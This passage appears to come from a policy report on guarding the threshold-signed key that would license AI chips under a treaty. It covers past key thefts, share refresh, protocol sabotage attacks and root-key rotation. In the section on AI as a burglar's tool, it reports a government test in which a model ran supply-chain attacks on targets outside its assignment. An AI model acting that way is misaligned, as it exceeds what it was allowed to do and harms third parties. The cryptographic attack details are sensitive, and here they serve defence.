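A device can also arrive already compromised. Users of more than 300 Ledger hardware wallets, small offline devices for storing keys, lost between $86 million and $93 million in 2026. Molly White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* traces the devices to a reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and an antenna that sent the secrets over the mobile phone network. If states bought their signing devices from one supplier, anyone with access to the shipments could tamper with them in the same way.

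### Thefts that nobody has discovered

These cases do not show how often guarded keys are stolen, because they include only thefts that someone discovered. Nobody has counted the keys that thieves copied without being noticed or the keys that stayed safe.

| Case | Required | Obtained | Time until discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ring | One custodian | Key lists at his posts, then at his recruits' | More than 17 years | His estranged wife called the FBI |
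| Ronin | 5 of 9 keys | 5 | Six days | A customer's withdrawal failed |
| Bybit | Several approvers | No keys; valid approvals | Same day | Missing money |
| Liquid | 11 of 15 keys | No keys; 11 signatures | Same day | Missing bitcoin |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 shares | Presumably at least 100 | Hours | Missing money |
| Lido | 5 of 9 keys | 1 | Not reported | The thief took about $3,800 |

The last case is Lido, a cryptocurrency service that relies on nine organizations to report data from the Ethereum blockchain. In 2025 a thief obtained one organization's key and took the $3,800 kept there to pay fees. Protos' *Lido oracle key compromise* reports that this exposed the theft and that Lido held an emergency vote to replace the key. If the thief had left the money alone, the theft might have gone unnoticed while the thief tried to steal four more keys. Even with all five, the thief could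 have made only small changes, because Lido's software limits what the nine organizations can do together.

Thefts of money tend to be noticed because the money is gone, though the Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days with $600 million missing. Copying a key share is harder to notice because nothing goes missing. The nearest parallels are Walker and Storm-0558, the hacking group that used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email in 2023. The published cases probably overrepresent careless and greedy thieves, who are not the greatest threat to a treaty. They also overrepresent badly guarded systems, so a state agency might do better than the table suggests.

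### Protection against the most capable states

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what the strongest attackers could do. It sorts attempts to steal AI models into five categories by the resources behind them. The lowest two cover amateurs and professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth is an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service or similar institution, and the fifth is a top-priority operation by the most capable of these. A top-priority operation might have about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion, and could last for years. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop such attacks.

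A quorum of shares that could unlock frontier AI training looks like a top-priority target, so states would need something like RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5). RAND's SL5 measures for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, include completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Nevo and colleagues thought AI companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

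Key shares are easier to protect than weights in one respect, because hardware security modules already let people use a key without being able to copy it. RAND wants new hardware that would do the same for models, and cites these modules as its example. But key shares are harder to protect in another respect, because they are so small. Weights can fill terabytes, so a slow connection delays a thief, but a typical key share is 32 bytes, so limiting the data that leaves the building would be useless. Physical isolation would work better, and it is practical for a device that signs a few times a year. A device that answers licensing requests all day needs some connection to the outside.

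All or nearly all members would also have to reach this standard. A thief who needs three shares out of five will pick the three worst-guarded states, so excellent security in the other two doesn't help. Large treaties will usually include some states with little experience of defending against a foreign intelligence service.

### AI as a burglar's tool

Past thefts may understate future ones because AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.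 A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, as the Bybit thieves did through Safe. Because the tests were simulated, they don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a guarded signing device.

There is less evidence from actual thefts. Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit* reports that Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, warned after the THORChain theft that AI may be making validators easier to compromise. This is his opinion, and Ledger sells devices for protecting keys. Protos reports that some people blamed AI for the Liquid theft. OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the attacker used it. 24 Канал reports 250 cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 by the time of the Liquid theft, compared with 146 in all of 2025. Losses were $1.4 billion, down from $2.7 billion, and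 the count doesn't separate hacks that used AI from the rest.

Defenders can use the same tools, and a flaw like EUCLEAK might not go unnoticed for 14 years today. The benefit depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the holders can act. Chainflip's validators installed their repair within about two days. Repairing a state's signing device might take months if its agency has to test and recertify any change before allowing it into the vault.

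## Refreshing the shares while keeping the same key

A thief can steal shares one at a time over several years, without ever being inside a whole quorum of agencies at once. Cryptographers call this kind of intruder a mobile adversary. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) began the study of this problem in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, with computer viruses in mind. Their attacker controls only a fraction of a network's machines at any moment but can move between them, and may eventually have infected them all. They showed that a secret shared across the network can still be protected if the machines keep dividing it into new shares and erase the old ones.

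Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues developed a more practical method for secrets that have to last, such as master signing keys, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). The holders replace all their shares at regular intervals, called epochs. Old and new shares don't work together, so a thief has to collect a whole quorum within one epoch. If a secret has to last five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, the thief has a week to collect a quorum instead of five years.

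This works only for threshold signatures, though under a multisignature a state could split its own key among several devices and refresh those pieces.

### How a refresh works

In the earlier example, three states had a quorum of two and the key was 7. The line 7 + 3*x* gave them the shares 10, 2 and 5, with all arithmetic modulo 11. To refresh the shares, each state picks a random line that is zero at *x* = 0 and secretly sends every other state the line's value at that state's number. Each state then adds the values it received, the value of its own line at its own number, and its old share to get its new share.

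| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| From State 1, which picked *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| From State 2, which picked 5*x* | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| From State 3, which picked 9*x* | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| New share (total, modulo 11) | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The three random lines add up to 15*x*, which is 4*x* modulo 11, so the states now hold points on the line 7 + 7*x*. The line's height at *x* = 0 is still 7. States 1 and 2 can check this with the same formula as before: 2·3 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A thief who stole State 1's share before the refresh and State 2's share afterwards has 10 and 10, and gets 2·10 − 10 = 10, which is the wrong key.

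Nobody assembles the key during the refresh, and no state learns another's share. The public key stays the same too, so the chips need no update. Larger quorums use higher-degree curves instead of the lines, and these curves also equal zero at *x* = 0.

A dishonest state could pick a line that isn't zero at *x* = 0, which would change the key, or send numbers that don't lie on one line. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have each state publish a disguised version of its slope. In a small example, the disguised version can be 2 raised to the power of the slope, modulo 23. State 2 picked the slope 5, so it publishes 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. State 3 has privately received the number 4 from State 2 and computes 2⁴ = 16. Because it is State 3, it then raises the published 9 to the third power and gets 729, which is also 16 modulo 23. Because the results match, State 3 knows that its number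 lies on the line State 2 committed to. Had State 2 used 5*x* + 1, State 3 would have received 5 and computed 2⁵, which is 9 rather than 16, so the check would have failed. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly recover the slope from its disguised version.

A full refresh has these steps:

1. Each state publishes its disguised slope and the encrypted contributions for the others, all under its signature.
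2. Each state decrypts the contributions meant for it and checks them.
3. Each state announces that it accepts the contributions, or accuses another state of sending a bad one.
4. Once all have accepted, each state computes its new share and erases the old one, along with everything else it used in the calculation.

An accused state can defend itself by revealing the disputed number and proving that it is the one it encrypted. Everyone can then see who was lying. The other states leave the liar's contribution out of their totals and carry on.

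Five states would exchange only 20 encrypted numbers, plus signatures and the values needed for checking. Officials could carry this data between isolated vaults on a storage device, so refresh doesn't seem to require connecting the vaults to a network.

### How much a refresh lowers the risk

Nobody knows how often spies would steal a state's key share, so any calculation has to use invented rates. Suppose that five states have a quorum of three, that each share has a 5% chance of theft every year, and that the thefts are independent. The system has to last ten years. The chance that a thief obtains a quorum from a single epoch follows from three formulas:

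```
q = 1 − (1 − a)^L
Q = sum, for j from s to N, of C(N, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(N − j)
P = 1 − (1 − Q)^(T/L) · (1 − c)^T
```

Here *a* is the yearly chance of theft for one share, *L* is the length of an epoch in years, and *q* is the chance that a given share leaks during one epoch. The thief can target *N* shares and needs *s* of them. *C*(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* shares out of *N*, and *Q* is the chance that at least *s* of them leak in the same epoch. *P* is the chance that this happens at least once in *T* years. The last factor allows for a flaw common to all the holders. Its yearly chance is *c*, which is set to zero for now.

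For an outsider, *N* is 5 and *s* is 3. With yearly refresh, *q* is 5% and *Q* is 0.116%, which adds up to about 1.2% over ten years. A participating state already has one share, so for it *N* is 4 and *s* is 2. Without refresh, the ten years are a single epoch.

| Refresh | Outsider | Participating state | Outsider, with common flaw | Participating state, with common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
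| Never | 32% | 53% | 38% | 57% |
| Yearly | 1.2% | 13% | 10.6% | 21% |
| Monthly | 0.01% | 1.3% | 9.6% | 10.7% |

Refresh helps much less against a member than against an outsider. An outsider must steal three shares in the same epoch, while a member needs to steal only two. When thefts are rare, making the epochs 12 times shorter cuts a member's chance of success by a factor of roughly 12, but an outsider's by roughly 12², or 144. If the members' own intelligence services are the likeliest thieves, treaty drafters should use the figure in the member's column. With yearly refresh that figure would be 13%, which seems high for a control on frontier AI.

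The last two columns add a 1% chance each year that someone finds and exploits a flaw common to all the holders' equipment. That alone gives a risk of about 10% over ten years, however often the states refresh, because the thief takes every share in the same epoch. The theft of about 100 Chainflip shares looks like such a case. With monthly refresh, nearly all of the remaining risk from an outsider comes from the common flaw. Refreshing daily would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a common flaw would cut it to about 5%.

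States could lower that chance by using different equipment. No supplier may equip three of the five states, since an outsider could then reach a quorum through that supplier alone. To protect against members as well, all five states would need different devices, because if two states have the same flawed device, any of the other three can steal both their shares and add its own.

Different devices may still run related software. According to *TSSHOCK* (2023), most open-source software for threshold ECDSA signatures follows one line of designs by Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024) found four ways for one corrupted participant to extract the entire key from popular signing protocols and their implementations. Three of these attacks needed 256 signatures, 16 signatures and one signature. An attack that needs only one signature leaves no time for a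 refresh. A refresh can stop a slower attack if it leaks partial knowledge of another state's share, which the refresh replaces, but not if it leaks partial knowledge of the key itself, which stays the same.

### Old shares that survive

A refresh protects the key only if the states erase the old shares. Ostrovsky and Yung say that protection against a mobile adversary is impossible unless machines can erase parts of their memory. Suppose each of the five states keeps a backup of its March 2031 share in a safe. A thief opens one safe in 2033, another in 2036 and a third in 2039. The three shares come from the same epoch, so together they reveal the key, which is still in use, even if the states have refreshed their shares every month since 2031.

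With a quorum of three, the old shares from any epoch are harmless if no more than two survive, including any held by a thief. So at least three of the five states have to erase theirs, and it is hard to see how a state could prove that it had. A government might also keep its old shares deliberately, in case it later wanted to sign without the others' consent. Three governments that did so could combine their shares at any time, even after leaving the agreement.

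This conflicts with Petrie's advice to keep several backups, because a state that follows that advice would have to find and destroy every backup after each refresh. With Herzberg and colleagues' method, a state could keep fewer backups, because the other holders can rebuild a lost share.

Suppose State 3 in the small example loses its new share, which was 6. States 1 and 2 hold 3 and 10. If they sent these to State 3, it could compute both its missing share and the key. So they first disguise their shares with random lines that are zero at *x* = 3. State 1 picks 2(*x* − 3) and State 2 picks 4(*x* − 3), and each tells the other the height of its line at the other's number. State 1 adds 7 and 3 to its share and gets 2. State 2 adds 9 and 7 to its share and gets 4. They send 2 and 4 to State 3, which draws the line through those points and reads off its height at *x* = 3, which is 6. This is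 the lost share, because the disguising lines are zero there. At *x* = 0 the same line gives 0 instead of the key.

Recovery also makes sabotage harder. If five states with a quorum of three check for missing shares and rebuild them in every epoch, an attacker who wants to stop signing has to destroy three shares in the same epoch. The states would need backups only for a disaster on that scale, and could keep just the latest set. But if all five states must sign, they can't recover even one lost share without a backup, because the remaining four don't have enough information to rebuild it.

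### Intruders who stay

The figures in the table assume that a thief loses access before the next refresh. A thief who is still inside the agency's computer during the refresh gets the new share too. Herzberg and colleagues count a machine that an attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in both the epochs before and after it.

Refreshing the shares helps much less if intruders stay. If every intruder remained for a year, an outsider's risk with monthly refresh would rise from 0.01% to about 3%, before counting any common flaw. If intruders never left, it would return to 32%, the same as with no refresh. John Walker, the Navy's key custodian, was an intruder who stayed. So the states have to remove intruders as well as replace the shares.

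Ostrovsky and Yung's method restarts an infected machine from a clean copy of its software in memory that nobody can rewrite. The machine must then generate new random numbers, or the attacker could predict its next moves from what they saw before the restart. Ostrovsky and Yung also assume that the defenders can detect infected machines and that infection spreads no faster than recovery. Both assumptions seem optimistic for a state's key share, since a skilled intruder may do nothing except copy 32 bytes. An agency would do better to reinstall the software before every refresh, without waiting for signs of infection.

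A restart wouldn't remove a disloyal official or an extra chip like the one in the tampered Ledger wallets. The agency could inspect or replace the device now and then, and change its custodians between epochs. Walker kept his access through successors he had recruited, so the new custodians would have to be people the old ones had no part in choosing.

An intruder may also copy the key that an agency uses to encrypt and sign its messages to the other states. The thief could later use that key to impersonate the agency in a refresh. Herzberg and colleagues therefore begin each refresh by replacing the message keys. Each agency announces a new key and signs the announcement with its old one. A thief with the old key can announce a false replacement, but the real agency will also announce one, and two different announcements with valid signatures prove publicly that someone has stolen the key.

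Refreshing the shares gives the states a small chance of discovering a theft that would otherwise leave no trace. A cautious thief could avoid discovery by keeping quiet, but would then be shut out. This protection depends on the real agency announcing its new key on time, so an agency that is offline during a refresh is easier to impersonate. The other agencies should probably confirm its identity in person before letting it back in.

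### States that refuse or drop out

A state may miss a refresh because of a power failure, a war or a political dispute. Under Herzberg and colleagues' method, the other states can continue without it. Its old share stops working with theirs, so it can't help sign anything until the others rebuild its share. If two of the five states drop out, the remaining three still form a quorum, but any one of them can block any license.

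A state might also refuse a refresh because it has secretly stolen a second share and needs only one more. The refresh would make the stolen share worthless, so the state has an incentive to delay, perhaps by complaining about the procedure or asking for more time to certify its device. If a refresh needed everyone's agreement, that state could block it. A treaty could fix the dates in advance and let the other states go ahead without a member that refuses.

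A large quorum can prevent the holders from refreshing their shares. Herzberg and colleagues guarantee that the holders can complete a refresh only if attackers control fewer than half of them and the honest holders can form a quorum by themselves. The largest quorum that meets these conditions is three out of five, or four out of seven. If the quorum is four out of five and three states are dishonest, those three can't reconstruct the key, but the two honest states can't refresh their shares by themselves.

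*Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) and *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) present refresh schemes for groups in which most members may be dishonest. These seem closer to what a treaty between rivals would need for a high quorum. But a scheme that keeps the key secret from a dishonest majority can't make that majority cooperate, so states that want a high quorum should expect some refreshes to fail.

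A state that keeps its share offline may not be able to join every refresh. Kondi, Magri and colleagues, in *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, studied refreshes in which some holders stay offline and update their shares later. They built a working version for a quorum of two, but most treaties would probably choose a larger one.

Communication delays can cause similar trouble. Herzberg and colleagues assume that all holders share a common clock and that every message arrives immediately, so an attacker who slows the network can make an honest holder look absent. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, gives a method that doesn't depend on timing and can withstand some of these attacks. States that refresh once a month may find it simpler to allow several days for each step.

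### Changing the members

States will join and leave over the life of an agreement. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows that the key can leak if departing members simply hand their shares to their successors. Suppose a group has five members and a quorum of three, and a thief can control at most two members of the old group and two of the new. Members 2 and 3 leave and pass their shares to their successors. The thief gets shares 1 and 2 by breaking into members 1 and 2 of the old group, then breaks into both successors and gets share 3 from member 3's successor. The thief now has enough shares to recover the key, without ever controlling more than two members of either group.

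The remedy is for the old members to create completely new shares for the new group. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes a version of this procedure as part of a post-quantum system for private database lookups. In the small example, States 1 and 2 hold 3 and 10. The recovery formula doubles the first and subtracts the second, so their parts of the key are 6 and −10, or 6 and 1 modulo 11. State 1 draws a random line that starts at 6, such as 6 + 5*x*, and State 2 draws one that starts at 1, such as 1 + 3*x*. Each member of the new group receives the height of both lines at its own number and adds them. A new State 4 would receive 4 and 2 and store 6. The two lines add up to 7 + 8*x*, so the key is still 7, and neither state has revealed its part. The old members can also raise the new group's quorum by choosing curves of a higher degree.

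The changeover is still dangerous, because a thief may have compromised two old members and two new ones at once. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by temporarily raising the number of shares needed. In the example with five members, the threshold rises from three to five during the changeover and then returns to three, so a thief with four shares still doesn't have the key. Hacking Distributed puts the communication needed for a group of 100 at 2 megabytes, compared with 5 gigabytes for the best earlier method. That saving is important for a blockchain but would make little difference to five governments.

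They would care more about what happens when something goes wrong. In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues say that existing methods for groups whose membership changes don't handle faults gracefully, and they propose one that also works when messages arrive late.

None of these methods removes the old share from a state that has left. A former member's old share is useless by itself, but if three of the five founding members leave and keep their shares from the same epoch, they can combine them to recover the key and license any chip that trusts it. Issuing new shares could be enough after one or two departures, but the remaining states need a new key if a quorum of former members could still have shares from the same epoch.

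### Sabotage during a refresh

One state could also damage the key during a refresh. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes such an attack, called Forget-and-Forgive, on software for threshold ECDSA signatures. A holder that received valid numbers replaced its old share with the new one, while a holder that received an invalid number stopped and kept its old share. A dishonest participant could therefore send valid numbers to some holders and invalid ones to the rest, leaving some with new shares and others with old ones.

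Suppose State 5 does this in a group of five with a quorum of three. States 1 and 2 now have new shares, States 3 and 4 have old ones, and neither pair can sign alone. State 5 has kept both its old share and its new one, so it can complete the quorum for either pair. The other four states can no longer sign without State 5, which gives it a veto that the treaty denied it. Aumasson and Shlomovits list the dangers for cryptocurrency as locked funds, lost funds and extortion. They add that in some cases an outside attacker on the network could carry out the same attack by corrupting selected messages.

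The developers' solution was a final round of confirmations, in which nobody saves a new share until every member of the new group has reported success. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library and a Dangerous Vulnerability* reports that the Dutch bank's signing library implemented this correctly. But the confirmations let a single participant stop the procedure by staying silent, as Aumasson and Shlomovits acknowledge. A state could therefore block every refresh, though this is much safer than splitting the group. Herzberg and colleagues' method of accusing and excluding cheaters prevents such blocking, but only if the quorum is low enough for the honest states to meet it without the others.

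Another attack can destroy the key. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how this can happen when software doesn't check the degree of each participant's curve. With a quorum of three, everyone should use a curve that three points determine. If one participant secretly uses a curve of much higher degree, the combined curve has that degree too, and recovering the key may take more shares than there are participants. In most refresh schemes that use the same kind of check as Herzberg and colleagues, this can make the key permanently unusable. The other participants have to count the disguised numbers each participant publishes, because a dishonest participant can get past the check by publishing more of them.

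For AI chips with a hardwired trust anchor, losing the key this way would be as bad as losing every share and backup. Monthly refresh over ten years means 120 chances for this to happen by malice or mistake. The states could protect themselves by signing a harmless test message with their new shares before erasing the old ones. Five states can form ten quorums of three, so they could test them all with ten signatures. However, the old and new shares would exist together for a little longer, and an intruder could copy both during that time.

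Refresh schemes may also have mathematical weaknesses. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) presents two types of attack on refreshes that add a random sharing of zero, in a setting with no limit on the attacker's computing power. It concludes that neither this technique nor creating new shares from the old ones is secure against a mobile adversary. Herzberg and colleagues claim security when the attacker has limited computing power and has compromised fewer than half the holders, so the two results may not conflict. Before relying on a published scheme, states would need a proof that covers their own quorum and membership, and an independent check that the software matches the proven scheme.

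### When a quorum leaks within one epoch

Refreshing the shares protects against a thief who needs longer than the time between refreshes to collect a quorum. Chainflip's attacker apparently needed less than three days. If Chainflip had kept the same key and only refreshed the shares, the attacker could have kept signing after every later refresh. States that refresh monthly would give a thief up to a month to obtain three shares, and a thief who succeeded once could sign for as long as the chips trusted the key.

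The refreshes would not reveal the theft. Each month the states would exchange numbers as usual, every check would succeed, and their test signatures would be valid, because the thief's copy of the key doesn't affect their shares. The thief's licenses would also be valid. To shut the thief out, the states would have to create a new key and get the chips to reject licenses signed with the old one.

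## Replacing the key that the chips trust

The states can make chips reject an old key only if the chips' trust anchor can be changed, which depends on where the manufacturer stored it.

### Where a chip can keep its trust anchor

Petrie's off-switch keeps its hardwired key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern. He also considers antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. He prefers mask ROM because someone has to write a key into antifuses after manufacture, and could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. Hardwiring removes this risk but makes it impossible to rotate the key. None of his countermeasures against theft of the licensing key replaces the key in a chip already in use.

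His design allows more than one hardwired key, so a manufacturer could include spares. An ECDSA public key takes about 512 bits and a bit of mask ROM needs roughly one transistor, so four spares would add about 2,000 transistors, or roughly 5%, to a security block. But the block would accept all five keys from its first day unless it also had changeable memory to record which key is current.

One-time fuses or antifuses could supply that memory. Each bit can change only once, so a chip could burn one bit per rotation and its owner couldn't reverse the count. Blank fuses could also store a key that didn't exist when the chip left the factory. In one variant of his design, Petrie budgets 2,000 antifuse bits per block for counting licenses, and the same number would hold seven 256-bit fingerprints of public keys. He notes that the high voltage needed to burn the bits comes from outside the block,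 and an attacker may be able to disable it. An owner who preferred the old key could therefore try to stop the chip from recording that the key had been retired.

The trusted key is easiest to replace if it is stored in updatable firmware. But the chip has to check the signature on each update, usually with another public key stored permanently in ROM or fuses. That key belongs to whoever signs the firmware, which for existing chips is the manufacturer. In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design, the states could take that role by approving updates themselves.

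| Storage | Who can change the key later | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM, one key | Nobody | Chips trust the leaked key for as long as they run |
| Mask ROM with spare keys and a fuse counter | Whoever may advance the counter | Chips move to the next spare, until the spares run out |
| Fuses with blank slots | Whoever may write to the slots | Chips take a new key, until the slots run out |
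| Updatable firmware | Whoever signs the firmware | An update brings a new key, unless the leaked key is the one that signs updates |

A 2023 theft from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI shows the danger of a leak when the matching key is in fuses. Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before the processor runs it. The manufacturer signs the firmware and burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses in the machine. After a ransomware gang published MSI's internal files, the security firm Binarly reported that they included Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products. Anyone with the files could then sign malicious firmware that a machine with a matching fingerprint would accept. MSI can't fix this by releasing new firmware, because the fuses can't be changed.

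An attacker still has to get the malicious firmware onto the victim's computer, which the victim wants to prevent. But the owner of an AI chip may be the thief or the thief's customer, and would then willingly install any firmware signed with the leaked key.

### A planned rotation

States do not need evidence of a theft to replace the key. CalyxOS, a project that builds a version of the Android phone system, generated new signing keys to be sure that no unknown copies were in circulation. States might also worry about unknown copies of a key whose shares have passed through several agencies and many custodians.

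The states would begin by generating the new key together. The procedure resembles a refresh, except that the random lines need not be zero at *x* = 0. Suppose State 1 picks 4 + 2*x*, State 2 picks 9 + *x* and State 3 picks 1 + 6*x*. The lines add up to 14 + 9*x*, or 3 + 9*x* modulo 11, so the new key is 3 and the shares are 1, 10 and 8. The usual formula gives the same key: 2·1 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Each state knows the value of its own line at *x* = 0 but not the values of the others, so none of them learns the key.

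The equipment needs as much care as the arithmetic. For its key ceremony, CalyxOS bought a computer from a randomly selected store just beforehand and kept it offline throughout. An operator read the software's fingerprint aloud so that everyone in the room could check it, and outside auditors had reviewed the scripts. Rival states would presumably want at least these precautions.

The old quorum then signs a message that names the new key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) introduced The Update Framework, a design for protecting software updates. A "root file" lists the trusted keys and the quorums. Under the framework's specification, a device accepts a new root file only if a quorum of the new keys has signed it as well as a quorum of the old keys. The old signatures authorize the change, and the new ones prove that the incoming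 holders can sign. AI chips would benefit from that proof, because a chip that switched to an unusable key might never be able to switch again.

Devices go through the root files in order, checking each against the one before. A chip that has spent three years in a warehouse can catch up if somebody has kept the files in between. Until it does, it still trusts the old key, so anyone who gathers a quorum of the old shares can direct it to a false successor. States therefore have to erase their shares of a retired key, just as they have to erase old shares after a refresh.

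For a while the chips accept both keys, because some chips will be in transit or under repair and owners need time to install the update. This overlap is safe only if nobody has stolen the old key. When it ends, the chips stop accepting the old key, but an owner could reverse the change by reinstalling old firmware that accepts it, unless something prevents this. Petrie and Aarne describe the standard protection against such rollback, in which a device compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and does not run an older version.

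### Two changes of the internet's root key

The closest thing to a large trial of such a rotation comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up the names for users. An extension called DNSSEC also lets resolvers check signatures on the answers, through a chain that ends at a single root key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains why that key is hard to change. No higher authority can vouch for a new root key, so the current one has to sign its successor, and every resolver has to receive the new key in time.

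A resolver that sees a new root key waits at least 30 days before trusting it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a forger would have to control the infrastructure for more than a month. If the genuine operators publish a list without the forger's key during that time, any resolver that sees the list restarts the wait. The same waiting period would protect AI chips less, because a chip sees only what its owner passes on. An owner working with the thief could show the chip only the forged key for 30 days.

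ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages the root key, planned the first change for 2017. ICANN says it postponed the change by a year after data showed that many operators hadn't updated their systems. The change went ahead on October 11, 2018, and ICANN reported only minor disruption.

The second change took place on October 11, 2026. The dates come from two IANA pages, *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and from JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). IANA is the ICANN department that runs the DNS root.

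| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | ICANN generates the new key |
| January 2025 | It publishes the new key, with the old key's signature |
| October 11, 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
| January 11, 2027 | ICANN is to revoke the old key |
| April 29, 2027 | It is to delete the old key |

Even with 21 months between the new key's publication and its use, nobody could say how many people the change would cut off. In July 2026, ICANN found that over 95% of resolvers had the new key, but it could count only those that report which keys they trust. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, tried to count users instead, by hiding test lookups in online advertisements. In April 2026 it found that, among users whose resolvers check signatures, under 20% had a resolver that trusted the new key. APNIC considers this result improbable. Adding one more test lookup lowered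 the figure from 17% to 12%, and only 7% gave a clear sign of not trusting the key.

Little went wrong when the key was changed. According to JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, ICANN announced on October 15 that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. JPRS's summary doesn't give the share of resolvers affected, and APNIC's difficulties suggest that a reliable figure will be hard to get. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated failures, including mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system that could no longer look up signed domains.

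Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found another failure in his year-old ASUS router. Its latest firmware, from August 31, trusted only the old root key, so the router rejected valid answers for Reddit's image servers and Reddit's pages loaded without their images. Volunteers who maintain alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the new key in February.

States would have some advantages over ICANN. Few companies make AI chips, and the chips must keep requesting licenses. Each request could include the number of the chip's current root file, so the states could count the chips that still needed the update. An owner could falsify the number but would have little reason to before a planned rotation, since a chip that missed the update would soon stop working.

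Chips that still trusted the old key would remain a risk. According to APNIC, about 0.5% of the DNS resolvers that reported their keys in March 2025 still trusted the original root key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019. The same fraction of a million AI chips would be 5,000, enough for one of the covert sites that Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to build.

ICANN could also take its time. SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a presentation to South Asian network operators, lists the options if systems proved unprepared: pause the change, extend a phase or temporarily go back to the old key. States replacing a stolen key couldn't go back to it, and every pause would give the thief more time to use it.

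### Microsoft's overdue key

Rotating a key protects against past thefts only if systems stop accepting the old key. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that links the group to China. The group used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the digital tokens that give access to accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but its systems still accepted it in 2023.

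Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual procedure contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. Microsoft had intended the key for consumer accounts only, but a flaw in its checks let tokens signed with it open business and government mail. The board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. If the theft happened before 2021, retiring the key on time would have made it useless.

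Officials in charge of AI chips would have an even better excuse to postpone rotating the key, since a failed rotation could halt data centers around the world. One remedy is to practice by rotating it regularly. APNIC recommends this for DNS keys, partly so that operators know the procedure, and ICANN aims to change the root key every three years (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). States could also try each rotation on a few hundred chips first.

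The chips could also enforce the key's retirement date themselves, so that nobody had to remember it. If Microsoft's systems had done this, its lapse would have caused an outage in 2021 instead of a theft in 2023. An outage may be the better failure for a control on frontier AI, though the owners of the chips would disagree.

### When the thief can sign the rotation

Chips accept a new key in a planned rotation because the old quorum has signed it, but after a quorum theft that signature is no longer evidence that the key is genuine. A thief with three of the five shares can generate a new key and sign it with both the old key and the new one, which satisfies both conditions of The Update Framework. The states may be signing a genuine replacement in the same week. A chip can't distinguish the two, so it accepts whichever arrives first and, once it has dropped the old key, rejects the other.

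Recovery therefore needs an authority whose secrets the thief doesn't have, and the chips have to recognize it before the theft. The DNS has a modest version of this, since IANA also distributes the root keys outside the DNS, in a file signed with a different key. If someone stole the root key, resolver operators could still get a genuine replacement and install it by hand.

For AI chips, the equivalent would be a standby key. The manufacturer would put its public half in every chip, and the states would keep shares of the private half offline until they needed them. Chips should accept this key only to name a new licensing key. A thief who stole it could still name a key of their own, so it needs even better protection than the licensing key. That seems feasible because the standby key might be used only once in ten years, and never to answer a data center's request. Petrie and Aarne leave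 room for such an arrangement by letting different types of update require approval from different stakeholders.

The standby shares would add little security if they were kept in the same vaults and on the same devices as the licensing shares. A flaw like the one suspected at Chainflip would expose both keys at once. Each state would need a second set of equipment from another supplier, and custodians who don't also guard the licensing share.

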